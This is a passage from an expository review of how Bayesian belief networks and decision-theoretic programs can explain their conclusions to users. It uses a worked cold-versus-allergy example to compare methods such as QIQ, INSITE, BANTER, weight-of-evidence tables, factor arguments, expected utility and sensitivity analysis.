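Harry could be surprised because the paw marks and the barking conflict, or because he has not seen how the dog affects the probability of a cold. In either case he would have good reason to accept the program's figure once he understood it. But if he disagrees with the builders, he may be right, because they assumed that only a cold or an allergy could make him sneeze. If he allows a 5% chance that something else, such as dust, would make him sneeze, the probability of a cold after the sneeze is 40% rather than 52%. The program's arithmetic is correct either way, so he needs an explanation that shows him the assumption, not one that only lets him check the arithmetic.

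### How people reason about the same problem

Henrion and Druzdzel recorded people thinking aloud as they worked on Harry's problem and others like it. Most answered the questions about Harry fairly easily, saying that a cold was about as likely as not after the sneeze, less likely after the paw marks, and more likely again after the barking. All three answers agree with the network. People almost never used numbers. They found the conclusions intuitive, at least in this small example, even though they did nothing like the program's arithmetic.

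Henrion and Druzdzel found two strategies in the recordings. In what they call qualitative belief propagation, a person moves from one event to the next and asks only whether each has become more or less likely. The argument from the barking to the dog, the cat, the allergy and the cold has this form. The other strategy, scenario-based reasoning, was more common. A person makes up one or more complete stories that fit the evidence and compares them. In one story, Harry has a cold, there is no cat, and the dog made the marks. In another, he has no cold and the cat has set off his allergy.

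Someone who considered every possible story and weighted each correctly would be doing exact Bayesian reasoning, but most people consider only a few. In the table, this roughly means ignoring the visits with both a cold and a cat. The probability of a cold is then 49% after the sneeze, 20% after the marks and 41% after the barking, instead of 52%, 27% and 45%. These figures are all a little low, but they still fall and rise at the right points. Leaving out a likely story causes a much larger error. If Harry never considered the possibility of a cat, he would conclude that he certainly had a cold.

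The paper does not report how many people took part or how often they used each strategy, so it is better evidence that people can reason in these ways than of how they usually reason. Henrion and Druzdzel cite an earlier study, *Critical decisions under uncertainty* (Kuipers, Moskowitz and Kassirer, 1988), as finding that people mostly describe likelihood in qualitative terms. In that study, three expert physicians thought aloud while working on a difficult medical decision, then answered questions about their reasoning. *Dealing with uncertainty, risks, and tradeoffs in clinical decisions* reports a similar analysis, in which expert clinicians made a chain of smaller decisions from the incomplete information they had, without forming an overall outline of the decision. A formal decision analysis, by contrast, sets out the options and their possible outcomes first, then compares them.

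People's intuitions can also be wrong. In another problem from Tversky and Kahneman's research, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. One company runs 85% of the city's cabs and another runs 15%. A witness, who identifies cabs correctly 80% of the time, says that the cab belonged to the smaller company. The probability that it did is

0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41

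The most common answer was 80%, which ignores the sizes of the two companies. In a second version, the companies were the same size but one accounted for 85% of accidents. The calculation is identical, but people now took the 85% into account, apparently because it suggested that the company's drivers were careless and so more likely to cause an accident.

A doctor who reasoned in the same way about her breathless patient would expect the probability of bronchitis to be around 80%, because 80% of people with bronchitis are short of breath. The correct figure of 31% would look like a mistake to her, and an explanation that only followed her intuition would leave her with the wrong number. Suermondt and Cooper point out that correct probabilities can be counterintuitive unless someone explains them, because people do not always revise their beliefs as probability theory requires. *How Humans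 Process Uncertain Knowledge*, a review written for people who build expert systems, concluded that human behaviour under uncertainty is often suboptimal and sometimes fallacious.

### The early objection and the dilemma

MYCIN's builders thought rules were clearly easier to explain. Clancey wrote that users found the Bayesian programs then in common use hard to follow because they were not designed to reproduce an expert's steps. The argument is appealing because a doctor who interrupted such a program would see only a partly finished calculation.

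Suermondt and Cooper report a stronger version of this view, citing Davis (1982) and Clancey (1983) as examples of developers who claimed that probabilistic reasoning was difficult, if not impossible, to explain. "Impossible" was too strong, because, as Suermondt and Cooper point out, a program for indigestion called GLADYS, which Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones described in 1984, could already print a table of the factors for and against its conclusion. Davis and Clancey were also writing before Pearl's 1986 article, so they were probably not thinking of programs with a causal graph that a doctor could inspect.

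Still, according to Sember and Zukerman, expert-system builders largely ignored Bayes' rule because it did not correspond to human inference, and devised new methods meant to resemble human inference more closely. Henrion and colleagues say that, besides the difficulty of explanation, many AI researchers had come to see decision theory as hopelessly intractable and unable to express the rich structure of human knowledge.

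Henrion and Druzdzel accepted that probability theory describes human reasoning poorly, but they did not think programs should copy people, since a program that did so would copy their mistakes too. They asked whether designers had to choose between "the unreliable and the inexplicable". Henrion and colleagues defend the formal method by comparing it to a calculator, which is useful because people are bad at mental arithmetic. The comparison is less helpful for explanation, because someone using a calculator has usually chosen both the numbers and the operation, while a doctor using a belief network has to rely on probabilities and arrows that someone else chose.

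The choice is necessary only if an explanation has to repeat the program's steps. One way to avoid it is to change the steps. *Toward a Science of Expert Systems* proposes "controlled degradation", deliberately weakening a formal method to make it easier to explain, and uses PATHFINDER, a program for diagnosis in pathology, as its example. Henrion and Druzdzel preferred to leave the calculation exact and base the explanation on the two strategies they had heard in their recordings. The user would then get the correct 45% and an argument about a dog, a cat and some paw marks, but the program would not have used that argument to calculate the figure.

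## What can a user be told about how a belief network reached its answer?

After the sneeze, the paw marks and the barking, Harry's program calculates a 45% probability of a cold. If he asks why, it can list 16 products, but it can also state its assumptions, weigh each finding, trace a finding's effect from one variable to the next, or compare possible explanations for what he has observed. Researchers have tried all of these methods since the 1980s, and Harry's network is small enough that they can be tested on it by hand.

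### Stating the assumptions

The network itself is the simplest thing to explain. Henrion and Druzdzel built a prototype called QIQ that turns a network's numbers into sentences. For Harry, QIQ prints that a cold is very unlikely (0.08), that a cat commonly (0.8) causes an allergy, and that a dog causes barking as often as not (0.5). It also prints that nothing except a cold or an allergy causes sneezing. If Harry suspects that dust made him sneeze, this last sentence shows him where he and the network's builders disagree.

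QIQ prints the numbers beside the words because people understand the words differently. Nuclear safety engineers, for example, mean something quite different by "uncommon" than physicians do. The meaning also depends on the event, since an "unlikely" allergy to an antibiotic may be far more probable than an "unlikely" death during an operation. Users can therefore choose between several tables of phrases or write their own.

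The phrases can still mislead. QIQ describes a probability of 0.52 as "slightly more likely than not" and one of 0.44 as "fairly unlikely", which sounds like a bigger gap than eight percentage points. Phrases for changes in probability can mislead too. Lacave and Díez describe an early scheme by Elsaesser that called any fivefold rise "a great deal more likely", even a rise from 1% to 5%. Elsaesser and Henrion later found that people's choice of such phrases depends more on the difference between two probabilities than on their ratio.

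A diagram can show some of the same information. The Elvira package colours an arrow according to whether the parent makes the child more likely, less likely, or either one depending on the child's other parents. Large diagrams are hard to read, so some packages let the user collapse part of a network into a single node.

All of this is the same before Harry sneezes as after. To explain the 45%, the program has to bring in what he observed.

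### Weighing each finding

The weight of evidence that a finding f gives to a hypothesis h is

W(h : f) = log [ P(f | h) / P(f | not h) ]

A positive weight favours the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means that the finding makes no difference. The weights are convenient because they add up. If the odds of h are P(h) / P(not h), Bayes' theorem becomes

log odds after the findings = log prior odds + W(h : f₁) + W(h : f₂ given f₁) + …

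in which each weight takes account of the findings already entered. With logarithms to base 10, a weight of +1 multiplies the odds by ten. Harry's balance sheet for a cold looks like this:

| | Probability of the finding with a cold | Probability without a cold | Weight | Log odds so far | Probability of a cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any finding | | | | −1.06 | 8% |
| Sneezing | 0.907 | 0.072 | +1.10 | +0.04 | 52% |
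| Paw marks | 0.191 | 0.573 | −0.48 | −0.44 | 27% |
| Barking | 0.150 | 0.068 | +0.35 | −0.09 | 45% |

GLADYS, the indigestion program that printed the factors for and against its conclusion, used weights of this kind. PATHFINDER, the pathology program, draws them as bars. The pathologist picks two diseases and a tissue feature, and the program draws one bar for each value the feature could take, showing how strongly that value would favour one disease over the other. Comparing two named diseases keeps the meaning of a bar clear. A weight for one disease against "not this disease" would depend on an average over all the other diseases, which changes as evidence comes in.

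Madigan, Mosurski and Almond (1997), in *Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks*, display the weights on the network's own diagram by varying the colour and thickness of its nodes and links. They also define the expected weight of a test, the average weight its possible results would have if the hypothesis were true. Suppose Harry has sneezed and seen the paw marks, and is wondering whether to listen for a dog. Barking would have a weight of +0.35. Silence would have a weight of only −0.04, since most houses have no dog and a dog may keep quiet. If he has a cold, he will hear barking with probability 0.15, so the expected weight is 0.15 × 0.35 − 0.85 × 0.04, or about 0.02. He can therefore expect to learn little by listening for a dog, even though the barking was informative when he heard it.

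Since the effect of a finding depends on when Harry learns it, so does its weight, as Lacave and Díez point out about the balance sheet that Madigan and his co-authors use. Here are three correct sets of weights for the same evidence:

| Order in which Harry enters the findings | Sneezing | Paw marks | Barking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing, paw marks, barking | +1.10 | −0.48 | +0.35 | +0.97 |
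| Sneezing, barking, paw marks | +1.10 | −0.13 | 0 | +0.97 |
| Paw marks, barking, sneezing | +0.97 | 0 | 0 | +0.97 |

If Harry enters the barking before the paw marks, the barking has a weight of zero, and he could reasonably conclude that the dog is irrelevant. Yet the paw marks then weigh −0.13 instead of −0.48 only because he has already entered the barking. A list with one number for each finding cannot show that one finding changes the weight of another. The order matters because the findings are not independent of each other even once Harry's health is known. The dog can cause both the marks and the barking, and the cat can cause both the marks and the sneezing.

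### Leaving a finding out

INSITE, which Suermondt developed in a 1992 Stanford dissertation and later tested with Cooper, avoids the problem of order. It removes one finding at a time and measures how much the final answer changes. The measure is the cross-entropy between the probabilities with all the findings, p₁, p₂ and so on, and the probabilities without the one removed, q₁, q₂ and so on:

cost of omission = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

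The cost is zero if removing the finding changes nothing. For Harry, using natural logarithms:

| Finding | Probability of a cold without it | Cost of omission | Probability of a cold with this finding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing | 8% | 0.49 | 52% |
| Paw marks | 52% | 0.01 | 8% |
| Barking | 27% | 0.07 | 8% |

By this measure the barking matters more than the paw marks, although it had the smaller weight in the first balance sheet. Without the paw marks, the barking is not evidence for or against a cold, so removing the marks removes both the −0.48 and the +0.35 weights, which nearly cancel.

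INSITE then finds the chains of variables that carry each finding's effect. The chain for the barking runs from the bark to the dog, the paw marks, the cat, the allergy, the sneezing and the cold. On the diagram, INSITE highlights the chains that agree with the overall result and shades the ones that conflict with it. Harry's overall result is a rise from 8% to 45%, so the chains from the sneeze and the barking agree with it, and the chain from the paw marks conflicts. INSITE can also describe a chain in words.

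INSITE can explain the results of any exact algorithm because it uses only the probabilities the algorithm produces. It therefore explains how the answer depends on the findings, but not how the program calculated it. The dependence on the findings is usually more useful to a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis.

Removing findings one at a time fails to show which ones matter when two findings duplicate each other. In an example from *BANTER* (Haddawy, Jacobson and Kahn, 1997), a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.1, either of two findings raises it to 0.8, and both together raise it to 0.81. Removing either one lowers the probability only from 0.81 to 0.8, so INSITE would report neither as important. Removing groups of findings as well solves this, but 20 findings form more than a million groups. Lacave and Díez call this kind of computation INSITE's main shortcoming, since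 it grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Šutovský (2013), in *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks*, tried to explain networks that detect disease outbreaks. These are an extreme case of the problem because they contain a separate subnetwork for every patient. He concluded that nobody could check all the combinations, and that existing methods rely on shortcuts. His own method uses the repeated structure and explains the subnetworks first.

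BANTER, a program for teaching diagnosis, simplifies INSITE. It enters each finding alone and checks whether the probabilities move in the same direction as they do when all the findings are present. For a hypothesis with several possible values h₁, h₂ and so on, the influence of finding f within the whole set of evidence e is the sum over those values of

log [ P(hⱼ | e) / P(hⱼ) ] × log [ P(hⱼ | f) / P(hⱼ) ]

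A finding's influence is positive if it moves the probability in the same direction as the evidence as a whole. In one of BANTER's cases, a 41-year-old woman has abdominal pain and tenses her abdominal muscles when the doctor presses on them, a sign called guarding. Her findings together raise the probability of gallstones from 12.8% to 22.7%. BANTER reports that guarding alone would raise it to 17.5% and her age alone to 17.2%. It also gives the path that links gallstones to guarding, in which gallstones can inflame the gallbladder and the inflammation causes guarding.

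A large network may have too many paths to show. BANTER rates each path by its weakest link, searches only paths below a set length by default, and displays about five for each finding. It ranks strong paths above weak ones, and short paths above long ones of the same strength.

The formula's advantage shows in a network for liver scans, where the hypothesis has 16 possible values. In an example from Haddawy and colleagues, the evidence raises the probability of one cancer from 13% to 99%. BANTER separately lists a finding that points the other way. The scan shows no capsule-like rim around the lesion, which on its own would lower the probability of that cancer to 10%.

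BANTER would give Harry a poor explanation. Neither the paw marks nor the barking changes the probability of a cold when entered alone, so BANTER would list only the sneezing. He would read that sneezing raises the probability to 52% and that the final probability is 45%, but not why it dropped. Haddawy and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They describe INSITE as testing whether a finding is necessary for the result and BANTER as testing whether it is sufficient, and they think combining the two would be useful.

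### Changing a finding

Leaving a finding out is different from supposing the opposite. If the program leaves out Harry's sneeze, the probability of a cold is 8%. If it is given the finding that he did not sneeze, the probability is below 1%, because a cold would very probably have made him sneeze. For the paw marks, the two figures are 52% and 67%. "What if I had seen no paw marks?" could mean either, so a program that answers such questions should make clear which one it has calculated. Elvira supports such comparisons by storing several versions of a case and colouring each variable according to whether its probability rises or falls between versions.

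Koopman and Renooij (2021), in *Persuasive Contrastive Explanations for Bayesian Networks*, answer questions of the form "why this outcome instead of that one?" They give the user a small set of findings that is enough for the actual outcome whatever the other findings are. They also give a small change to the findings that would have produced the other outcome.

Suppose Harry asks why the program favours "no cold", at 55%, over "cold". He can be told that the paw marks are enough to make "no cold" more likely, whether or not he sneezes and whether or not a dog barks. If he had looked and found none, "cold" would have been more likely, at 67%. This explanation is short and easy to remember, but it covers only what determines which outcome is more likely. It leaves out the barking, which raised the probability of a cold from 27% to 45%, because "no cold" was still more likely afterwards.

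### Following the signs

None of these methods explains to Harry why a dog is relevant to his cold. INSITE's chain comes closest, since it lists the right variables in the right order, but he still has to work out why the chain should raise his belief in a cold rather than lower it.

Henrion and Druzdzel's qualitative propagation gives the reason. It builds on work by Michael Wellman, who replaced a network's numbers with signs. An arrow is positive if the parent makes the child more likely whatever values the child's other parents have, and negative if it always makes the child less likely. All the arrows in Harry's network are positive.

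The effect of a finding can travel along an arrow, from cause to effect, or against it, from effect to cause. In both cases the step takes the arrow's sign. The effect can also pass between two causes of something that Harry has observed. This step is negative if the causes compete to explain the effect, as they do under the condition for explaining away, and positive if they need each other, like the flammable material and the source of ignition. The signs then multiply along the path, so two minuses make a plus. QIQ explains the barking in four steps:

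| Step | How the effect travels | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The barking is evidence of a dog | Against an arrow | + |
| The dog helps to explain the paw marks, so they are weaker evidence of a cat | Between two causes | − |
| With a cat less likely, an allergy is less likely | Along an arrow | + |
| The allergy now explains less of the sneezing, so a cold is more likely | Between two causes | − |

The product of the four signs is positive, so the barking makes a cold more likely. People who thought aloud about the problem gave nearly the same argument.

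The explanation is reconstructive, since the program builds it separately from the calculation, but it has a mathematical basis. Henrion and Druzdzel prove the rule for competing causes from Bayes' theorem, and if the signs along a path multiply to a plus, the exact probability cannot fall. This guarantees the direction of the change but not its size, so Harry would get the same four steps whether the barking had raised the probability of a cold to 28% or to 90%.

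A plus and a minus from separate paths combine to a question mark, because the net effect depends on the probabilities. For example, the doctor might learn that the breathless patient has bronchitis. Bronchitis suggests that he smokes, which makes lung cancer more likely, but it also explains his breathlessness, which makes lung cancer less likely. With the probabilities that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published for this network in 1988, learning of the bronchitis lowers the probability of lung cancer from about 10% to 8%. If the doctor knew nothing else about the patient, including whether he was short of breath, the same news would raise it from 5.5% to 7%.

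Conflicts like this arise even in Harry's network if he asks about all his findings at once. The sneeze counts for a cold, the paw marks against it and the barking for it, so the method can explain each finding in turn but not the overall rise from 8% to 45%. Lacave and Díez describe a remedy by Renooij and van der Gaag, who mark each influence as strong or weak and let a strong one override an opposing weak one. This settles some conflicts but brings back a rough version of the numbers.

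### Comparing stories

QIQ's other method keeps the numbers and drops the chain of steps. It follows the scenario-based reasoning that Henrion and Druzdzel heard more often in their recordings. If Harry asks about a cold when he has only sneezed, QIQ lists the most probable stories with a cold and the most probable stories without one:

| Story | Probability |
|---|---|
| Harry has a cold, and there is no cat and so no allergy | 0.47 |
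| Other stories with a cold | 0.06 |
| Harry has no cold, and a cat has set off his allergy | 0.48 |

It then explains why the two leading stories are so close. The first requires a cold, which is much less likely than no cold (0.08 against 0.92), and the second requires a cat, which is similarly unlikely (0.1 against 0.9). These two improbable events roughly cancel out, and the remaining stories make a cold slightly more likely than not, at 0.52.

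QIQ keeps the list short by grouping minor stories together, as long as they make up less than 15% of the probability on their side, and by mentioning only differences that exceed a factor of 1.2. Even in this small example, the printed explanation leaves out the 80% chance that a cat sets off the allergy, although its factor of 1.25 is just large enough for QIQ's rule to include it. A reader who multiplies the two printed comparisons therefore finds that the first story should be 0.78 times as probable as the second, whereas the true ratio is 0.98.

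Stories can be used where signs fail, because their probabilities can be added however many paths connect the variables. They are less good at explaining why a finding mattered. Stories with a cold and no cat have a total probability of 18% before the barking and 38% after it. Harry can see from the two lists that these stories have become more likely, but he has to work out the reason himself, so the lists complement the four-step argument rather than replace it.

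The method also relies on a few stories holding most of the probability. Henrion and Druzdzel say that two to four often do in real cases, but they give no count of cases to support this. Ten yes-or-no variables allow 1,024 combinations, and if the probability is spread thinly across them, a short list will leave most of it out. Probability may also be the wrong basis for choosing which stories to show. Henrion and Druzdzel suggest that, in medicine, an improbable story in which the patient dies may deserve to be shown ahead of a more probable one with no serious consequences.

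### Why the most probable explanation is a diagnosis

Many researchers use "explanation" in a narrower sense. Judea Pearl and others define the most probable explanation of the evidence as the most probable combination of values for the unobserved variables. A program that finds this combination returns it without the alternatives or a comparison between them.

Harry's sneeze shows how little the most probable explanation reveals about the reasoning. If the program considers only the cold, the cat and the allergy, the most probable explanation is that a cat has set off his allergy and he has no cold, with probability 0.48. Yet the probability that he has a cold is 0.52, because the explanations that include a cold add up to more. If the program must also fill in the dog, the barking and the paw marks, the most probable explanation becomes that Harry has a cold in a house with no animals and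 no marks, even though the evidence is the same. That explanation has probability 0.38, while the best one with a cat and no cold has only 0.24. A house without a cat very probably has no dog and no marks either, so adding those details lowers the probability of its explanation only a little. A house with a cat may or may not have marks, so its probability is split between the two cases.

Lacave and Díez criticise several algorithms for assigning values to every variable, including ones that nobody is interested in. Shimony proposed leaving out variables that do not affect the probability of the evidence. Gámez and his colleagues also tried leaving out values that are normal, such as the absence of meningitis.

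Such pruning gives a better diagnosis, but it does not explain to a doctor why the program's answer for her patient is a smoker with bronchitis. The output does not show which findings favoured that combination, how close the next best one came, or what would have changed the result.

### Explaining what the user did not expect

A program can waste a user's time by explaining changes she finds obvious, so Sember and Zukerman begin with what she is likely to expect. If belief in a hypothesis rises with its causal support, as she would expect, the program needs only one sentence to report the rise and its cause.

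If belief in a hypothesis moves in the opposite direction to its support, the program searches the rival hypotheses for the reason. In one example with three hypotheses, belief in the first falls although its support has risen. The program reports to the user that the evidence has practically eliminated the third and has increased support for the second more than for the first.

When the evidence against the third hypothesis is weaker, ignoring that hypothesis would be wrong. In a variation on the example, belief in the first hypothesis stays at 16% although its support has risen. The program's explanation to the user first treats the third hypothesis as ruled out by the evidence, in which case the second would gain at the expense of the first. It then brings back the third with its reduced support, which helps the first enough to cancel that loss.

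With more hypotheses, the program sorts the rivals by how well the evidence supports them and sets aside weakly supported ones that would have produced the expected result. Sember and Zukerman call these explanations "concocted" because each picks out one cause of the surprise and ignores other interactions that contribute to it. They defend this by arguing that a complete account would be much longer.

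The method would never produce one of its longer explanations for Harry, because with only two possibilities, cold and no cold, more causal support for one always means more belief in it. The method also explains a change in only one variable at a time and, as Lacave and Díez point out, applies only to networks with a single path between any two variables.

Zukerman later worked with McConachy and Korb on the Nice Argument Generator, a program that models the user's beliefs in more detail. It keeps two belief networks, one for the program's knowledge and one for the user's. It builds its argument from the parts the two networks share, and it can also analyse a user's argument and try to refute it. This approach is more promising for someone like Harry, who has his own ideas about dust, than assuming that every user starts from the same expectations.

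### Which findings belong in the same argument?

The balance sheet treated each finding separately, while the four-step account combined the barking, the paw marks and the sneeze into one argument. Neither approach suits every case. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) proposed a way for the program to determine whether to combine findings, and *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) developed it further.

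A factor argument is a part of the network that leads from one or more findings to the variable the user is asking about. Each step passes through one of the network's probability tables. The program calculates the effect of the whole argument on that variable and compares it with the product of the effects of its parts. If the two are equal, the parts are independent and the program can present them separately. If they differ by more than a chosen threshold, it presents them together.

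Sevilla and colleagues illustrate this with abstract variables, represented here by two fair coins and an alarm that sounds only if both land heads. By their measure, a head on the first coin favours the alarm by 3 to 1, and so does a head on the second. Multiplying these ratios gives 9 to 1, but two heads make the alarm certain, so the two findings belong in one argument.

The program turns each argument into sentences, starting with the strongest argument. If the breathless patient has an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis, the program's direct style states that the X-ray is evidence of tuberculosis or cancer, and that this, together with the absence of tuberculosis, is strong evidence of cancer. Its contrastive style states that tuberculosis or cancer would usually point to cancer anyway, and that the absence of tuberculosis makes cancer even more certain. The contrastive style makes explaining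 away easier to follow because it separates what the X-ray contributes from what the absence of tuberculosis adds.

The method's weakness is the formula for the strength of a step. For each value of the variable at the end of the step, the program calculates

effect = Σ (table entry × evidence from earlier steps) / Σ (table entry)

where both sums run over all the other variables in the table. Take the step from Harry's sneeze to a cold. If he has a cold, the probabilities of sneezing with and without an allergy are 0.99 and 0.9, which add up to 1.89. If he has no cold, they are 0.9 and 0, which add up to 0.9. The lower sum is 2 in both cases, so the sneeze favours a cold by 1.89 to 0.9, or 2.1 to 1. The correct ratio is 12.6 to 1. The formula counts the entries with and without an allergy equally, although Harry has only an 8% chance of an allergy before he sneezes.

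Applying the ratio of 2.1 to his prior odds gives a cold a probability of 15% instead of 52%. Adding the paw marks to the same argument lowers the estimate to 13%, and then adding the barking raises it to 14%, so the estimates at least move in the right directions. But the program might not combine the findings at all. At a threshold of 0.5, which Sevilla uses in several examples, the interaction between the sneeze and the other two findings is too small to count. The dog is then missing from the explanation again, because the paw marks and the barking have no effect on a cold when taken separately.

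Sevilla and his co-authors call the formula a heuristic. They tested it on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables, comparing its probabilities with those of a standard algorithm on 200 randomly chosen questions per network. The average error for a network was between 7 and 14 percentage points. The method ranked the probabilities well, with correlations of at least 0.92, but it generally overstated how strong the arguments were, though in Harry's case it understates their strength. In Sevilla's earlier tests, the average error on the breathless patient's network was about 8 points, compared with 17 for always repeating the prior probability. One answer in twenty was wrong by about 28 points or more.

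Processing time also limits the method to networks of around 20 variables unless someone finds a faster algorithm. The errors matter more to the user. The program can still display the exact probability from the standard algorithm, but the words beside it come from the approximate one. Harry would read that his sneeze makes a cold "moderately" more likely, when the correct ratio corresponds to "strongly" on the same scale.

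## How can advice from a quantitative decision model be explained?

Suppose Harry accepts that he has a 45% chance of a cold. He may still not know whether to cancel a visit to his grandmother, because that also depends on how bad it would be to infect her and how much they would both mind missing the visit. To make sense of a program's recommendation, he would have to understand these values as well as the probability.

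### Expected utility

Decision theory uses a number, called utility, for how good an outcome is. One way to set the scale is to give the best outcome 100 and the worst 0, then ask a person about gambles. If she thinks that living with occasional chest pain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, then living with the pain has a utility of 90. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

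EU(a) = P(o₁ | a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ | a) × U(o₂) + …

Here a is the action, and o₁, o₂ and so on are its possible outcomes. The theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility. *From knowledge bases to decision models* (Wellman, Breese and Goldman, 1992) traces this recommendation to axioms about preferences and probability, so anyone who accepts the axioms should accept the recommendation.

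A decision tree sets out choices and chance events in the order they happen. Each choice branches into the available actions, each chance event branches into its possible results, and each path ends in a utility. A program works backwards from the ends of the paths, averaging the utilities at each chance event and keeping the best branch at each choice.

An influence diagram is a belief network with extra nodes for decisions and for utility. In an example from Wellman and his co-authors, an airline has a report of smoke from an engine and must decide whether to replace the engine or try to repair it on the aircraft. The unknown fault affects the smoke, and the fault and the decision together affect whether the aircraft will be ready for its flight. The utility node weighs the aircraft's availability against the cost of the work.

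The diagram includes this trade-off, so a user can see it and object to it. In Henrion and colleagues' account of the two advisers on apple trees, the rule-based one simply recommended fungicide when its rules indicated a possible infection, while the influence diagram included the cost of treatment and the value of a healthy tree.

The diagram still omits some of the builder's reasons. The chance that the aircraft will be ready depends on the time until departure, the spare parts at hand and the other demands on the maintenance crew. These are fixed for a single decision, so the builder only takes them into account when choosing the probability. A program can then quote the probability but cannot give the reasons for it, just as MYCIN could print a rule but not the medical grounds for it.

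### Treat or wait?

In an invented example, a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that her patient has a disease, and she can treat him now or wait. The utilities run from 0 for death to 100 for a healthy patient who avoids treatment.

| | Disease present (0.3) | Disease absent (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 90 | 95 | 93.5 |
| Wait | 40 | 100 | 82 |
| Advantage of treating | +50 | −5 | |
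| Advantage × probability | +15 | −3.5 | +11.5 |

A program could justify its advice by reporting that 93.5 is more than 82, but the doctor would learn little from this because each total combines four numbers. The bottom row is more useful because it shows that treating gains 15 points from the chance that the patient is ill and loses 3.5 from the chance that he is not.

If the probability of disease is p, treating is ahead by 50p − 5(1 − p). This is zero when p is 5/55, or about 0.09. The doctor could therefore read:

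> Treating the patient now is better than waiting, even though he probably does not have the disease, because leaving the disease untreated would do about ten times as much harm as treating him unnecessarily. Waiting would be better only if the chance of disease were below about 9%, and the estimate is 30%.

The explanation addresses the most likely objection, that the program recommends treatment for a disease the patient probably doesn't have. Explaining the 30% probability, however clearly, could not answer that objection, because it is the utilities that justify treatment at that probability.

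### What would change the advice?

The 9% figure comes from a sensitivity analysis, which involves varying the numbers in a model to find out which could change the result. Henrion and his co-authors recommend asking whether a factor is likely to change the decision, rather than whether it might be relevant. The same test can guide what an explanation includes, since a doctor with little time needs to know about the factors that could change her choice.

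The doctor may doubt the utility of 95 for unnecessary treatment. Waiting becomes better only if that utility falls below about 79, so she need not worry about whether 95 or 90 is right. But she should ask the patient how much he dreads the side effects, because if he would rate unnecessary treatment at 75, the expected utility of treating falls to 79.5 and he should wait.

Varying one number at a time can be falsely reassuring. If only the probability of disease changes, from 30% to 20%, treating is still ahead by 6 points. If only the utility of unnecessary treatment changes, to 83, treating is ahead by 3.1 points. If both change, waiting is ahead by 3.6 points. INSITE had a similar problem when it removed findings one at a time.

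The doctor may also wonder whether to order a test first. Derks and de Waal describe the same-decision probability, which is the probability that she would make the same decision if she learned the values of variables she cannot yet observe. If the test detects 80% of cases and correctly clears 70% of people without the disease, a negative result would lower the probability of disease from 30% to 11%. This is a large drop, but 11% is still above the 9% threshold for treatment, so she should treat whatever the result. The same-decision probability is therefore 100%, and the test cannot help her choose.

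With a test that is right 90% of the time in both groups, a negative result lowers the probability to less than 5%, and she should wait. Sixty-six in every hundred patients would have a negative result, so the same-decision probability is only 34%. Yet testing first raises the expected utility only from 93.5 to 95.15, before counting the cost of the test. This gain of 1.65 points, the test's expected value of information, is small because most of the patients who avoid treatment gain only 5 points each, while the few whose disease is missed lose 50. An explanation that gave only the 34% would make treating now look like a worse choice than it is.

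A recommendation to test first is harder to explain than a recommendation to treat, because its value depends on what the doctor will do afterwards. A useful explanation would include the plan to treat after a positive result and wait after a negative one. Out of a hundred patients, this plan would spare 63 an unnecessary treatment and leave three with untreated disease. Each further test or treatment adds more branches to the plan, and a complete explanation soon becomes as large as the decision tree.

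### Explaining a tree without numbers

Human decision analysts manage to give useful, intuitive explanations of decision trees. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, set out to make a computer do the same for doctors. Their program, QxQ, explains in three steps why one branch of a tree has a higher expected utility than another:

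1. It looks for differences between the branches that account for the gap. These may be differences in structure, or inequalities between corresponding numbers.
2. It chooses an explanation technique and applies it to the most significant variables. The result is a symbolic expression that justifies the decision.
3. It turns the expression into English, without any formulas, probabilities or utilities.

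The treat-or-wait decision can illustrate the procedure. Both actions lead to the same two possibilities with the same probabilities, so the structure of the tree gives no reason to prefer either. (If the treatment were an operation that could kill the patient, its branch would contain an extra event, and the program could mention it.) The utilities do differ. Treating is much better than waiting if the disease is present, 90 against 40, and slightly worse if it is absent, 95 against 100. The first difference contributes more to the result. A symbolic expression could record these two comparisons and their relative importance, and in English it might become:

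> Treating is better because it helps a patient with the disease a great deal and harms a patient without it only a little.

That sentence is accurate, and a doctor can follow it without knowing what expected utility is. But it would also be true if the probability of disease were 10%, when treating is better by only half a point. At 5%, the comparison of benefit and harm would still hold, but waiting would be better. Without the numbers, the doctor can't tell a clear recommendation from a marginal one, or work out whether her own, lower estimate of the probability would reverse it. A phrase such as "fairly likely" would be too vague for either purpose.

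Sometimes the size of the difference is the most informative part of the advice. If the apple expert had read only that the fungicide was worthwhile, not that it was barely worthwhile, he would have had no reason to reconsider his intuition. It therefore seems better to keep one or two numbers, such as the 9% and the 30%, than to remove them all.

Langlotz and his co-authors concluded that explanations of this kind "may be more persuasive and acceptable to clinicians" than those from decision analysis or symbolic methods alone. In a later proposal to develop QxQ, whose abstract appears in the research-grant database Grantome, the applicants planned to extend the method to cost-effectiveness models and to Markov models, in which a patient moves between states of health over repeated periods. They also planned to pilot the program in an outpatient clinic, survey the physicians who used it,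 and then design a study of its effect on patients, so they did not yet have clinical evidence when they applied. Persuasion alone would also be a poor measure of success, because a fluent sentence without numbers might persuade a doctor to follow marginal advice that she had good reason to question.

### Explaining a weighted score

Some decisions are difficult because the objectives conflict, even if nobody doubts what each action will lead to. An additive model gives each action a score on every objective and adds up the scores according to their importance:

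U(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a)

where uᵢ(a) is the score of action a on objective i and wᵢ is the weight of that objective.

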